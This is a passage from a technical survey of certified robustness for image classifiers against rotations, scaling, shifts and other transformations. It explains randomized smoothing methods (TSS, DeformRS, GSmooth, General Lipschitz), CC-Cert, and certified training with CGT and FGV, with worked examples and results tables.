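For example, suppose the squared distances at two neighbouring fine angles are 0.010 and 0.012, L is 1,000 per radian and h is 0.00001 radians. The limit on the squared distance is 0.011 + 0.005 = 0.016, so the distance is at most 0.126. If this is the largest value in the range and the pixel noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the certificate requires Φ⁻¹(p_A) > 2.53 at every copy. The base classifier must then correctly classify at least 99.4% of the noisy versions of each copy.

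The two levels save time because only the first runs the network, which may have to classify thousands of noisy images at each angle. A second-level angle only requires rotating the image and measuring a distance. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 556 first-level angles with 200 fine angles in each gap, and computed M in less than two seconds per image on ten parallel processes. With a single level, the same precision would require about 111,000 votes per image instead of 556. M doesn't depend on the network, so a developer can compute it once for a test set and reuse it for every classifier.

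### The Lipschitz constant for rotation

Li and colleagues give a formula for L that sums a contribution from every pixel and colour channel:

L = Σ 2 · d · Δ · m

Here d is the pixel's distance from the centre of the image. As the angle changes from one copy to the next, the pixel's source point crosses one or more interpolation cells. Δ is the largest difference in brightness between corners within any one of these cells, and m is the highest brightness at any corner. TSS computes the sum for each pair of neighbouring copies and keeps the largest. A pixel in a uniform area has Δ = 0 and contributes nothing. A pixel with d = 10 whose source point crosses an edge with Δ = 0.8 and m = 0.9 contributes 14.4.

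The formula follows from how fast source points move. When the angle changes by one radian, a source point travels a distance d, and the brightness can change by at most √2 · Δ per pixel width travelled. The square of a difference changes at twice the difference times this rate, and the difference can't exceed m. Multiplying these gives a constant of 2√2, so the 2 in the published formula is too small in the worst case. It is still large enough when neighbouring copies are close together, because the difference between them is then far below m. This condition is met if no source point moves by more than half a pixel from one copy to the next. On CIFAR-10, with 556 copies over at most 60 degrees, the outermost source points move by about 0.03 pixels.

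A Lipschitz constant requires brightness to change continuously, but pixels near the edge can change abruptly when new areas rotate into the frame. TSS prevents this with a circular mask like that of Fischer and colleagues, which blacks out about a fifth of a square picture. The mask also makes the certificate independent of what fills the corners, whether it is a program's padding or real scenery recorded by a turned camera.

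For scaling, pixels still jump to black as the shrinking image's edge moves past them. The number of jumps is at most the number of rows plus the number of columns, and TSS can compute where they occur. It uses enough copies that no gap between them contains more than one jump, then separately bounds the part of the gap on each side of the jump.

### Stopping the vote early

With 10,000 noisy images for each of 556 copies, certifying one CIFAR-10 image would take more than five million runs of the network. Li and colleagues reduce this number with *progressive sampling*. The certificate requires only proof that the radius around each copy exceeds M, not the exact radius. TSS therefore classifies noisy images in small batches, updates its lower bound on p_A after each batch, and moves on to the next copy as soon as the radius exceeds M. If a copy still fails after 10,000 noisy images, TSS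 stops without certifying the range, because every copy must pass.

The saving depends on how close M is to the largest provable radius. Suppose σ = 0.5 and there are 556 copies, with the error level of 0.001 divided equally among them. If M is 0.5, p_A must exceed 0.841, and 77 noisy images with the right label are enough to prove it. If M is 1.0, p_A must exceed 0.977, which takes at least 575 such images. Once M is above 1.5, even 10,000 correct labels are not enough.

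Checking after every batch also means the stated error level is slightly too low, because each check is another chance for a lucky run of correct labels to push the bound too high. TSS divides the error level by the number of copies but not by the number of checks. On ImageNet it works in batches of 128 and may check a copy up to 79 times, so the chance of a false certificate is guaranteed only to be below about 8%. The true figure is probably much lower, because successive checks share most of their data.

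### How much pixel noise to add

The standard deviation σ of the pixel noise determines how far the certificate reaches and how well the classifier works. Li and colleagues compared three values of σ on ImageNet, using the same 500-image evaluation, and for each value they trained the base classifier on images with that level of noise.

| Noise σ | Rotation up to 30°: certified | Rotation: clean accuracy | Scaling up to 30%: certified | Scaling: clean accuracy |
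|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.8% | 55.6% | 7.2% | 58.8% |
| 0.50 | 30.4% | 46.2% | 26.4% | 50.8% |
| 1.00 | 20.0% | 32.2% | 17.4% | 33.8% |

The 30.4% figure for rotation covers every angle up to 30 degrees in either direction, whereas the ImageNet figures from Fischer and colleagues formally cover only random attacks.

Too little noise keeps the radius too small, and too much lowers the classifier's accuracy. With several hundred copies and 10,000 noisy images for each, the radius can't exceed about 3σ, which is 0.75 at σ = 0.25 and 1.5 at σ = 0.50. M depends on the photograph and the spacing of the copies, not on σ. At σ = 0.25, the radius is often too small to reach from one copy to the next, so TSS certifies only 18% of the photographs that the classifier gets right. At σ = 0.50 it certifies 66% of them. At σ = 1.00 it certifies a similar share, 62%, but the noise hides so much of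 the picture that the classifier gets only a third of the clean photographs right.

Using more copies would bring them closer together and reduce M, so less noise would be enough. But it would also require more votes, and Li and colleagues report this trade-off between tight bounds and computing time.

Pixel noise greatly reduces accuracy on ImageNet photographs. An ordinary network of the same design has a clean accuracy of 74.4%, which is 28 percentage points higher than that of the classifier with the best certified accuracy for rotations. The classifier for shifts, which adds no pixel noise, loses only about two points. On CIFAR-10, σ = 0.05 is enough for rotations, and clean accuracy falls only from 89% to 83%. A 224 × 224 photograph has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, and its outermost pixels move about seven times as far per degree of rotation. Neighbouring rotated copies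 of a photograph therefore differ much more at the same spacing in degrees, and it takes more noise to cover the difference.

### Adding brightness changes and small pixel errors

A rotated picture may also be slightly lighter or darker than the original. Smoothing with pixel noise alone can't certify against this brightness change, because adding 0.2 to every value of a 224×224 colour photograph moves it an L2 distance of 78, while the largest provable radius at σ = 0.50 is about 1.5.

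TSS solves this by adding one more random number to the noise, a brightness change with standard deviation σ_b that is the same for all pixels. The condition for rotation and a brightness change of up to b₀ becomes

√( M² + (σ·b₀/σ_b)² ) < r

where r is the smallest radius among the copies, as before. To allow for an additional pixel error of length up to e, TSS replaces M with M + e. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues use σ = 0.5 and σ_b = 0.2. With M = 1, a brightness change of up to 0.2 raises the required radius from 1 to 1.12, and a pixel error of up to 0.05 raises it further to 1.16. Certified accuracy for rotations of up to 30 degrees falls from 30.4% to 26.8% with the brightness change, and to 26.6% with both.

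TSS handles other combinations the same way, adding noise to the parameters that combine exactly and using closely spaced copies for those that don't. This works well as long as only one parameter needs copies. Combining rotation and scaling requires copies over a two-dimensional grid, and 556 values of each parameter would make about 309,000 copies, each with its own vote. Li and colleagues say their theory covers such combinations, but they tested rotation and scaling only separately.

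## 2021 to 2023: smoothing for deformations and transformations with no composition rule

TSS needs a separate mathematical analysis for each kind of transformation. Between 2021 and 2023, several groups looked for a single theory that would handle many transformations. Their methods cover more transformations than TSS, but some give weaker guarantees.

### DeformRS: noise on the pixel coordinates

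The displacements from all the pixels of a deformed image to their source points in the original form a *vector field*. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021), in *DeformRS*, add random noise to this field instead of to the brightness values. Write I(X, p) for the image that results from reading X at the coordinates p. Their smoothed classifier averages the output of the base classifier over many images I(X, p + ε), where ε is a random displacement for every pixel. Its answer stays the same for any extra field ψ that satisfies

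‖ψ‖₂ ≤ (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) with Gaussian noise, or

‖ψ‖₁ ≤ λ · (p_A − p_B) with uniform noise between −λ and λ,

where ‖ψ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the displacements.

This covers deformations of every kind, but only tiny ones. On CIFAR-10, Alfarra and colleagues certified about 60% of the images for deformation fields with a length of up to 2 pixels. Shifting all 1,024 pixels by a distance s gives a field of length 32s, so a length of 2 pixels corresponds to shifting the whole image by only a sixteenth of a pixel.

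Deterministic bounds can cover larger displacement fields on small networks. In *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020) let every pixel move by up to a distance δ horizontally and vertically, and require the displacements of neighbouring pixels to differ by at most γ. They compute an interval for each pixel's value, add bounds that are linear in its displacement, and pass both to a verifier along with the limit γ. For one CIFAR-10 network with δ = 0.4, the share of images certified rose from 38% with no limit on γ to 69% with γ = 0.001. With δ = 0.5 and the same γ, it was 53%. They advise using specialized methods such as DeepG for rotations, which move the outer pixels too far for this method. On a CIFAR-10 image, a rotation of 2 degrees moves pixels at the edge by more than half a pixel.

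For larger deformations, Alfarra and colleagues put the noise on the few parameters that generate the field. With coordinates measured from the centre, the displacement of the pixel (n, m) is:

| Transformation | Parameters | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | θ | (n(cos θ − 1) − m sin θ, n sin θ + m(cos θ − 1)) |
| Translation | t₁, t₂ | (t₁, t₂) |
| Scaling | α | ((α − 1)n, (α − 1)m) |
| Affine | a, b, c, d, e, f | (an + bm + e, cn + dm + f) |

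Affine maps include every combination of rotation, scaling, shear and shift. The two radius formulas are the same, but they now limit the change in the parameters.

DeformRS uses uniform noise for rotations, and its worst case is the same as for TSS with uniform noise. In that case, a rotation of size r moves a share r/(2λ) of the votes from class A to class B, so A stays ahead as long as r < λ(p_A − p_B). With λ = 54 degrees, certifying a radius of 10 degrees requires a lead of only 0.185.

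The next table compares the certified accuracy of DeformRS with the figures that Alfarra and colleagues give for the 2020 version of TSS.

| Transformation | CIFAR-10: DeformRS | CIFAR-10: TSS | ImageNet: DeformRS | ImageNet: TSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 10° | 91.8% | 63.8% | 39.0% | 33.0% |
| Scaling up to 20% (15% on ImageNet) | 90.3% | 58.4% | 42.8% | 31.0% |
| Shift up to 5 pixels | 88.8% | 84.8% | 48.2% | 63.3% |

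The reported radii also extend to very large angles. With λ = 162 degrees, 82% of CIFAR-10 images are certified at 90 degrees and 72% at 150 degrees. On ImageNet with λ = 108 degrees, clean accuracy is 40%, and 35% of images are certified at 30 degrees. The ImageNet row for λ = 90 degrees must contain an error, because it lists 17% of images as certified at 180 degrees and the formula can't give a radius above λ.

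### What the attacker controls in DeformRS

These numbers are high partly because DeformRS avoids the interpolation problem. Its theorem compares the images I(X, p + ε) with the images I(X, p + ψ + ε), each interpolated once from the original X. If an attacker rotates X and submits the result, the classifier can only rotate that result again, which adds a second interpolation that the theorem doesn't cover. BaseSPT, the uncorrected method of Fischer and colleagues, has the same gap, and random rotations within its computed radius changed the predicted class of almost half the CIFAR-10 images tested.

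For affine maps, the gap would remain even with perfect interpolation, because composing two maps doesn't add their parameters. Enlarging an image by 20% twice enlarges it by 44%, while adding the two parameters gives 40%.

The DeformRS certificate applies when the attacker chooses the setting of a program that deforms the image, and the classifier can add its noise to that setting before the program runs. It gives no guarantee for a photograph that someone has already rotated. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of certification is "more relaxed", but argue that it matters for simulators and generative models, where an attacker may have access to such settings.

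DeformRS describes its assumption as similar to that of Mohapatra and colleagues. But Mohapatra and colleagues certify an ordinary network, which classifies the rotated image without rotating it again, so their certificate covers an attacker who supplies an already rotated image, as does DeepG's. For rotations of up to 2 degrees combined with shears of up to 2%, DeformRS certified 91% of CIFAR-10 images and DeepG certified 54% of the correctly classified ones, but DeepG's guarantee is stronger.

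Ignoring the second interpolation also saves time. Alfarra and colleagues report that certifying rotations on CIFAR-10 takes 12 seconds with DeformRS and 462 seconds with TSS.

### GSmooth: a network that imitates the transformation

Some distortions have no convenient formula from which to derive a certificate. Rotational blur, for example, smears an image as if the camera had turned during the exposure. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a neural network, called a surrogate, to imitate such a distortion. It has the form

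H( F₁(θ) + F₂(X) )

where F₂ encodes the image, F₁ encodes the strength θ of the distortion, and H turns the sum of the two codes into the distorted image.

Randomizing θ alone is not enough. Smoothing works when every small change by the attacker has the same effect as a small change in the noise. The attacker's distortion changes thousands of values in the code of the image, and a single random number can't reproduce all those changes. GSmooth therefore adds a second kind of noise, θ′, with a separate random number for each value of the code:

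H( F₁(θ) + θ′ + F₂(X) )

Suppose the attacker slightly increases the strength of the distortion, which moves the code of the image by a vector u per unit of strength. Increasing θ moves the sum by a vector w per unit, which is constant because Hao and colleagues make F₁ linear. The change in θ can therefore account for w, and a change in θ′ has to account for the remainder, u − w. If θ and θ′ have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the size of both changes relative to the noise is

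M = √( 1/σ₁² + ‖u − w‖²/σ₂² )

and the certified radius is

R = (1/(2M*)) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where M* is the largest value of M over the range of strengths. If u = w everywhere, this is the usual radius with σ₁. With σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.1 and a remainder of length 0.2, M* is 2.83. At p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.45. More noise in θ′ would recover some of the radius, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

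An attacker applies the real distortion, not the surrogate. Hao and colleagues prove that if the surrogate's image is always within a distance ε of the real one, the radius for the real distortion is at least R(1 − Aε), where A depends on the slopes of the surrogate's layers. They state that their results include this correction and that the error is negligible in practice, but they publish no values for ε or A. Measuring ε on test images doesn't bound it for every image and distortion strength. They also find M* by numerical search, and if the search misses the maximum, the computed radius is too large. The certificates therefore depend on estimates that their stated confidence level doesn't cover.

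The table gives certified accuracy for four distortions. CIFAR-100 has images like those in CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes. The last column gives accuracy under an attack that searches for the most harmful distortion strength.

| Distortion | Largest strength | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotational blur | 10 | 95.9% | 39.7% | 27.2% | 45.0% |
| Defocus blur | 5 | 89.2% | 25.0% | 13.1% | 25.5% |
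| Zoom blur | 0.5 | 93.9% | 44.6% | 14.2% | not reported |
| Pixelation | 0.5 | 87.1% | 45.3% | 30.2% | 49.2% |

Accuracy under attack is never below certified accuracy, as it should be if the certificates are correct. This is weak evidence that they are, because the attack is gradient-based, and gradient-based attacks missed many failures in the experiments of Engstrom and colleagues. An ordinary network had 33.1% accuracy under the same attack with rotational blur, 12 percentage points lower than GSmooth.

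TSS still does better on rotation and scaling. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, GSmooth certified 65.6% of the images and TSS 70.6%. For scaling of up to 30%, the figures are 54.3% and 58.8%. Hao and colleagues suggest that the Lipschitz bound Li and colleagues derived for rotation is tighter than the one GSmooth gets from a surrogate. The two methods are closer on resolvable transformations, and GSmooth is ahead on CIFAR-10, with 82.2% against 80.8% for shifts of up to 20 pixels and 67.4% against 63.6% for Gaussian blur.

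### General Lipschitz: computing the certificate numerically

Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023), in *General Lipschitz*, return to resolvable transformations, where two in a row equal one. A combination of shift, blur, contrast and brightness can be resolvable and still have a radius formula that is hard to work out by hand, so they compute the certificate numerically. Let h be the smoothed classifier's score for the correct class, which must be above one half, and let β be the attacker's parameters. The procedure has four steps:

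1. Find the fastest rate at which h could change as β changes. To do this, draw random transformations, compute how quickly the probability density of each changes with β, and sort them. The worst base classifier returns the class on those with the highest rates, up to a total share of h.
2. Bound this rate by a product p(h) · g(β), in which one factor depends only on the score and the other only on the attack.
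3. Compute ξ(h), the integral of 1/p(h), and ĝ(β), the integral of g along a path from no transformation to β.
4. Certify every attack on the path if ĝ(β) < ξ(1/2) − ξ(1 − h).

The right-hand side measures how far the score is from a tie, and the left-hand side is an upper bound on how much of that distance the attack can cover. For a single additive parameter with Gaussian noise, ξ(h) is σΦ⁻¹(h) and the condition becomes |β| < σΦ⁻¹(h), the usual radius. Since ξ and ĝ don't depend on the image, they only have to be computed once for each transformation, which took 3 to 200 seconds in the experiments.

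Korzh and colleagues compared their method with TSS on 500 ImageNet photographs, using 1,000 random transformations of each:

| Transformation | General Lipschitz | TSS |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 59% | 59% |
| Contrast and brightness | 62% | 59% |
| Shift up to 56 pixels in both directions | 49% | 28% |
| The same shift, with brightness up to 0.2 | 46% | 2% |

The differences in the last two rows must come from something other than a better certificate, such as training, the noise level or numerical error. Composing two shifts or two brightness changes adds their parameters, and for additive parameters with Gaussian noise, the TSS radius is already the largest provable from the votes. Using TSS with 100,000 samples, Li and colleagues certified more than half of their photographs for even larger shifts.

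The 46% figure is hard to explain. A shift of 56 pixels in both directions has a length of 79 pixels, but with the listed noise of 30 pixels and 1,000 samples, the usual formula can't prove a radius above about 73 pixels, even if every sample gets the correct label.

Numerical error could make the certificates too generous, because the program estimates ξ and ĝ from samples and interpolates between grid points. The stated error level of 0.001 covers only the estimate of h. Korzh and colleagues found that the functions changed little with more samples, and that a coarse grid overestimates ĝ, which is safe. But a coarse grid also gave higher values of ξ, which may be unsafe. The method doesn't apply to interpolated rotation or scaling, so shifts are the only geometric transformation in their experiments.

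### CC-Cert: bounding the chance of failure

A smoothed classifier has to run the base classifier many times for every prediction. *CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) leaves the network unchanged and gives a weaker guarantee, a bound on the probability that a randomly drawn transformation changes the prediction. An image can be certified even if some rotation angles in the range change the prediction, as long as such angles are rare enough.

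Let d be half the gap between the two highest class probabilities on the original image, and let Z be the largest change in any class probability after a random transformation. The answer can change only if Z is at least d. For any positive t,

P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E(e^(tZ)) / e^(td)

This is the Chernoff-Cramér bound. CC-Cert estimates the average on the right from 200 random transformations and picks the best of 500 values of t. It repeats this 30 times, keeps the largest result and divides it by 0.9 as a safety margin. If Z were always 0.05 and d were 0.3, t = 100 would give a bound of e⁻²⁵, or about one in 70 billion.

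Sampling alone can't support such a small number. If the network fails on one in 10,000 of the transformations, there is a 55% chance that the 6,000 draws miss every failure. The proof therefore assumes that the standard deviation of e^(tZ) is about as large as its mean, which makes the chance that the bound is too low less than one in a trillion. But rare failures of this kind can make the standard deviation a hundred times the mean, and draws that missed the failures would not reveal this. The theorem then allows a 99% chance that the bound is too low.

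On CIFAR-10, a network with standard training had a clean accuracy of 91.2%. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, it classified 73.4% of the images correctly at all 20 angles in a grid test. CC-Cert bounded the chance of failure below one in 10,000 for 71.0% of the images, and below one in ten billion for 64.6%. With scaling and brightness changes combined, 10.4% of the images met the stricter limit, but only 10.2% passed the grid test. Both figures are shares of the same test set, so at least one image that met the stricter limit failed the grid test.

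Pautov and colleagues say that they don't consider worst-case transformations and that the gap between these and random transformations needs study. Researchers still use the method. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026), for example, applies it to compressed networks.

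## 2019 to 2023: training networks so that they can be certified

The number of images a verifier can certify depends on the network as well as on the bounds. Balunović and colleagues showed this on MNIST by training the same small network in six ways and running DeepG on each version, with shifts of up to 2 pixels in both directions. Two versions had almost equal clean accuracies, 99.0% and 99.1%, and random shifts made them misclassify only 4% and 1% of the images. Yet DeepG certified 46.5% of the correctly classified images for the first and 77.0% for the second.

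The six versions use different combinations of three techniques:

- Augmentation shifts each training image at random by up to 4 pixels.
- Adversarial training searches for the pixel noise, within a fixed limit, that most increases the network's error, and trains the network on the noisy image.
- DiffAI computes interval bounds on the class scores for all images within the noise limit, and trains the network on the worst scores that these bounds allow.

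| Training | Clean accuracy | Random shifts found a failure | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.7% | 52.0% | 0% | 12.0% |
| Adversarial noise | 98.9% | 45.5% | 0% | 20.2% |
| DiffAI | 98.4% | 51.0% | 1.0% | 17.0% |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 4.0% | 0% | 46.5% |
| Augmentation and adversarial noise | 99.1% | 1.0% | 0% | 77.0% |
| Augmentation and DiffAI | 98.0% | 6.0% | 42.0% | 66.0% |

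Training with augmentation makes the network classify shifted images correctly, but leaves half of the images undecided. Training with adversarial noise alone helps little, because the network still misclassifies nearly half of the shifted images. Using both cuts the undecided share to 22%. Interval bounds can certify many images only when the network is trained with DiffAI and augmentation, but that network misclassifies twice as many clean images as the best version.

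### Why robustness to pixel noise helps

The gap between DeepG's lower and upper lines for a pixel has the same effect on the proof as noise in that pixel, because the verifier has to allow for any brightness between the two lines, including values that no shift produces.

A simple case shows how much this matters. Suppose the margin between two classes is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights wᵢ, and the two lines for each pixel are at most g apart. The verifier's bound can then fall below the true margin by up to

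g · Σᵢ |wᵢ|

For example, two networks might both classify every shifted image correctly with a margin of 2, where g is 0.03. If the absolute weights sum to 100 in the first network and 20 in the second, the bound can be 3 too low for the first, so the proof may fail, but it is at most 0.6 too low for the second, so the proof succeeds.

Pixel noise of up to ε can lower the margin by ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ|, which contains the same sum. Training against noise keeps this sum small, which also reduces what the verifier loses. In a deeper network, narrower ranges also tighten the ReLU relaxations. For example, the upper line's largest gap above the ReLU shrinks from 0.75 for bounds of −1 and 3 to 0.075 for bounds of −0.1 and 0.3.

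### CGT: training on the bounds of the transformation

Adversarial training and DiffAI apply the same noise limit to every pixel, but a small shift barely changes a digit's black background and strongly changes its edges. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, replaced the uniform noise with pixel bounds computed from the transformation itself. Their method, Certified Geometric Training (CGT), minimizes the loss

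a · ℓ( scores on X_κ ) + (1 − a) · ℓ( worst-case scores from κ − ν to κ + ν )

Here ℓ is the usual training loss (cross-entropy), κ is a random transformation parameter, ν is half the width of a sub-interval around κ, and a sets the balance between the two terms. The worst-case scores are the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bounds for all the others. If the correct class has the highest of these scores, the bounds prove that the network classifies the image correctly for every parameter in the sub-interval.

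For example, suppose the score of the correct class lies between 3 and 5, and the scores of the two other classes lie between 1 and 2 and between 0 and 1. The worst-case scores are 3, 2 and 1, which give a loss of ln(1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻²) = 0.41. The midpoints, 4, 1.5 and 0.5, give a loss of 0.11. Training can reduce the worst-case loss by moving the scores apart or by narrowing the intervals.

CGT draws a new κ for each batch of training images and includes only the sub-interval around it in the second term, because including every sub-interval of the range would take too long. Over many batches, these random sub-intervals cover the range.

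CGT introduces the second term gradually so that training converges. On CIFAR-10, the first 30 of 120 epochs (passes through the training set) use only the ordinary loss. After that, *a* falls steadily from 1 to 0.5, and *ν* rises from zero to its final value over 60 epochs.

Yang and colleagues choose the final ν so that the widest pixel interval in each training image, averaged over the images, is close to the limits commonly used in training against pixel noise, such as 0.2 on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10. This takes less than a minute. If the trained network does poorly on held-out images, they reduce ν and train again.

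### FGV: a verifier fast enough for training

CGT needs new pixel bounds for every batch, and earlier verifiers were far too slow to compute them. DeepG typically takes a few seconds for one image and one sub-interval. Yang and colleagues found that even the interval method from Semantify-NN, the 2019 framework of Mohapatra and colleagues, took 23 seconds for a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images. At that rate, the pixel bounds alone would take more than nine days for the about 35,000 batches in the 90 epochs after the warm-up.

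These methods are slow partly because each pixel needs a different calculation. One source point may stay inside a single interpolation cell while another crosses several, so the programs handle the pixels one after another. Yang and colleagues' Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) gives every pixel the same calculation, which a graphics processor can run for all of them at once:

1. For every pixel of the new image, compute an interval for each coordinate of its source point.
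2. Compute an interval for the bilinear weight of every pixel in the original image, including the distant ones that contribute nothing.
3. Discard the zero weights, typically more than 99% of the total, and store the rest with their positions.
4. Multiply the stored weights by the brightness values of the original image, and add up the products that belong to the same new pixel.
5. Pass the resulting brightness intervals through the network.

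The first three steps depend only on the transformation and the size of the image, so FGV performs them once for a whole batch.

Yang and colleagues give the example of an image three pixels square, scaled up or down by up to 2%. The top-left pixel has brightness 0.55, and its source point stays within about 0.02 of it in each direction. The pixel's own weight is therefore between 0.96 and 1. Its two side neighbours, with brightness 0.50 and 0.53, have weights of at most 0.02, and its diagonal neighbour has a weight of at most 0.0004. From these ranges, FGV calculates a brightness between 0.53 and 0.57. The true brightness never exceeds 0.55, because the weights can't all reach their maximums at the same scaling factor.

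For the batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, FGV computed the pixel bounds in 0.0026 seconds, about 8,600 times as fast as Semantify-NN. FGV was still 200 times as fast on an ordinary processor with one image at a time, so the graphics processor accounts for only part of the speedup. A full CGT training run on CIFAR-10 takes about 12 minutes.

FGV compensates for its loose bounds by splitting the parameter range into very small intervals, which Cohen and colleagues describe as a very effective way to gain precision. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, it uses 240 sub-intervals of a quarter of a degree. For a combination of scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness on CIFAR-10, it uses 640,000 sub-intervals and checks them all in 2.7 seconds per image.

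### Results on full test sets

Yang and colleagues compared CGT and FGV with the best earlier combination, DeepG on networks trained with augmentation and adversarial noise. They used the same network designs and computer for both. DeepG was so slow that its figures cover only 100 images per experiment, while FGV's cover all 10,000 test images. The certified figures are shares of all images tested, so DeepG's figures for CIFAR-10 are well below those given earlier, which were shares of correctly classified images only.

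| Transformation, up to the stated amount either way | Earlier training: clean | DeepG: certified | DeepG: time per image | CGT: clean | FGV: certified | FGV: time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST** | | | | | | |
| Rotation 30° | 99.1% | 86% | 19 s | 99.1% | 94.2% | 0.0005 s |
| Shift 2 pixels, both directions | 99.1% | 77% | 368 s | 99.2% | 89.8% | 0.009 s |
| Scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 99.3% | 34% | 155 s | 99.1% | 92.6% | 0.005 s |
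| Shear 2%, rotation 2°, scaling 2%, contrast 2%, brightness 0.001 | 99.2% | 72% | 72 s | 99.1% | 96.3% | 0.024 s |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | |
| Rotation 10° | 71.2% | 65% | 78 s | 80.5% | 63.2% | 0.47 s |
| Rotation 2°, shear 2% | 68.5% | 39% | 19 s | 70.1% | 51.0% | 0.26 s |
| Scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 73.2% | 43% | 163 s | 71.3% | 42.3% | 2.7 s |

The gain is largest for the MNIST transformation with scaling of up to 5%, where certified accuracy rises from 34% to 92.6% with almost no change in clean accuracy.

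The CIFAR-10 results are mixed. CGT's clean accuracy for rotations is nine points higher, but its certified accuracy is about the same, so FGV certifies a smaller share of the images that the network classifies correctly. Small differences in this table mean little, because the 100 images used for DeepG seem slightly easier than average. On those images, FGV certified 65% for rotations and 49% for the last combination.

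The speed-ups range from 60 times in the last row to about 42,600 times for MNIST rotations. These are averages over batches of 10,000 images that share the first three steps, so the speed-up would be smaller for a single image.

Yang and colleagues also certified networks on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, which no deterministic geometric verifier had handled. They used a seven-layer network and a WideResNet, a larger residual network.

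| Transformation | Seven layers: clean | Seven layers: certified | WideResNet: clean | WideResNet: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shear 2% | 27.3% | 18.7% | 35.5% | 25.7% |
| Scaling 2% | 26.1% | 15.2% | 33.1% | 21.3% |
| Rotation 5° | 26.0% | 13.1% | 32.2% | 17.4% |

Certification took at most about a second per image. A classifier that misclassifies two thirds of its clean images has little practical use, but low accuracy is common in certified training at this scale. Yang and colleagues cite clean accuracies of 21.6% and 27.8% for the same two designs trained against pixel noise of up to 1/255. They also applied CGT to a network that steers a car.

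### The price in clean accuracy

To separate the effect of CGT from that of FGV, Yang and colleagues trained the same networks in other ways and certified all of them with FGV. The interval training in this table resembles DiffAI and uses the same noise limit for every pixel.

| Training | MNIST shift: clean | MNIST shift: certified | CIFAR-10 rotation: clean | CIFAR-10 rotation: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
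| Augmentation | 99.4% | 0% | 83.7% | 0.04% |
| Augmentation and adversarial noise | 99.4% | 0% | 76.7% | 38.8% |
| Augmentation and interval training | 98.5% | 82.6% | 62.2% | 46.4% |
| CGT | 99.2% | 89.8% | 80.5% | 63.2% |

On CIFAR-10 rotations, CGT lowers clean accuracy by three points compared with augmentation alone, while interval training with uniform noise lowers it by more than 21. The uniform noise was far stronger than necessary. It allowed each pixel a range of 4/255, or about 0.016, whereas the pixel intervals in CGT averaged 0.00027.

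The intervals can be this narrow because a rotation has only one parameter, which lets FGV cut its range into tiny pieces. Rotation with shear has two parameters, and equally fine cuts in both would multiply the number of pieces. For rotation with shear, CGT trained the network with pixel intervals about 33 times as wide, and clean accuracy was only 70.1%, even though the rotations did not exceed 2 degrees. The width of the sub-intervals thus seems to affect accuracy more than the size of the certified range.

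Developers can adjust this trade-off through ν. In the rotation and shear experiment, training with sub-intervals the same width as those used for certification gave 73.5% clean and 45.6% certified accuracy. Doubling the width gave the 70.1% clean and 51.0% certified accuracy reported above. At three times the width, clean accuracy fell to 66.6% and certified accuracy did not improve further, at 50.8%.

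All these networks are small. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Fischer and colleagues used for comparison in their smoothing experiments had a clean accuracy of 91%, so requiring a deterministic certificate lowers accuracy by more than the three-point gap between CGT and augmentation.

### Networks that suit one verifier

FGV certified no images against shifts for an MNIST network trained with data augmentation and adversarial noise. DeepG certified 77% for a network with the same design and type of training. A certified accuracy of zero can therefore be due more to the verifier's limits than to the network's lack of robustness.

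Comparing CGT with earlier work is complicated because CGT trains a network to have narrow interval bounds, and FGV uses interval bounds to certify it. The results show that this pair does better than DeepG with adversarial training on most of the benchmarks, but they don't show that CGT networks are more stable under actual rotations and shifts. DeepG results for CGT networks would help to show how much of the gain comes from more stable networks and how much from networks that suit FGV, but Yang and colleagues publish none. FGV's certificates are still valid, because the method is sound however the network was trained. But FGV is of limited use for a network already trained by someone else, whereas Cohen and colleagues report certificates on TinyImageNet without any geometric training.

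CGT networks are also specialized to the changes they are trained on. In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) tested the three types of CIFAR-10 network against pixel noise of up to 2/255. They could certify only 1.6% of images for the network trained on rotations, and 32% and 33% for the other two. They certified 61% for a larger network trained against several kinds of pixel noise. The 1.6% is consistent with the very narrow pixel intervals in CGT's rotation training, which expose the network to almost no noise.

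Jiang and colleagues also ran FGV on networks trained only against pixel noise. On MNIST, one of these networks did almost as well as CGT for the combination of small shears, rotations and scalings, with 95.7% certified against 96.3%. For shifts of up to two pixels, it reached 21%, compared with 90% for CGT. On CIFAR-10, the same training method gave 35% for rotations and 41% for rotation with shear, compared with 63% and 51% for CGT. The noise-trained network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 51%.

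## 2018 to 2025: searching the parameter range for the worst case

The deterministic verifiers described so far bound every pixel and then every neuron, which restricts them to fairly small networks. Another approach skips the pixel bounds and runs the classifier on the image transformed at selected parameters, then uses a limit on how fast the scores can change to rule out failures between those parameters. Researchers have applied it to large ImageNet classifiers that had no special training, at a few seconds per image. But they estimated the limit instead of proving it, so a positive result is weaker than a certificate.

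### Ruling out failures between evaluations

The quantity to bound is the margin, the score of the correct class c minus the highest other score:

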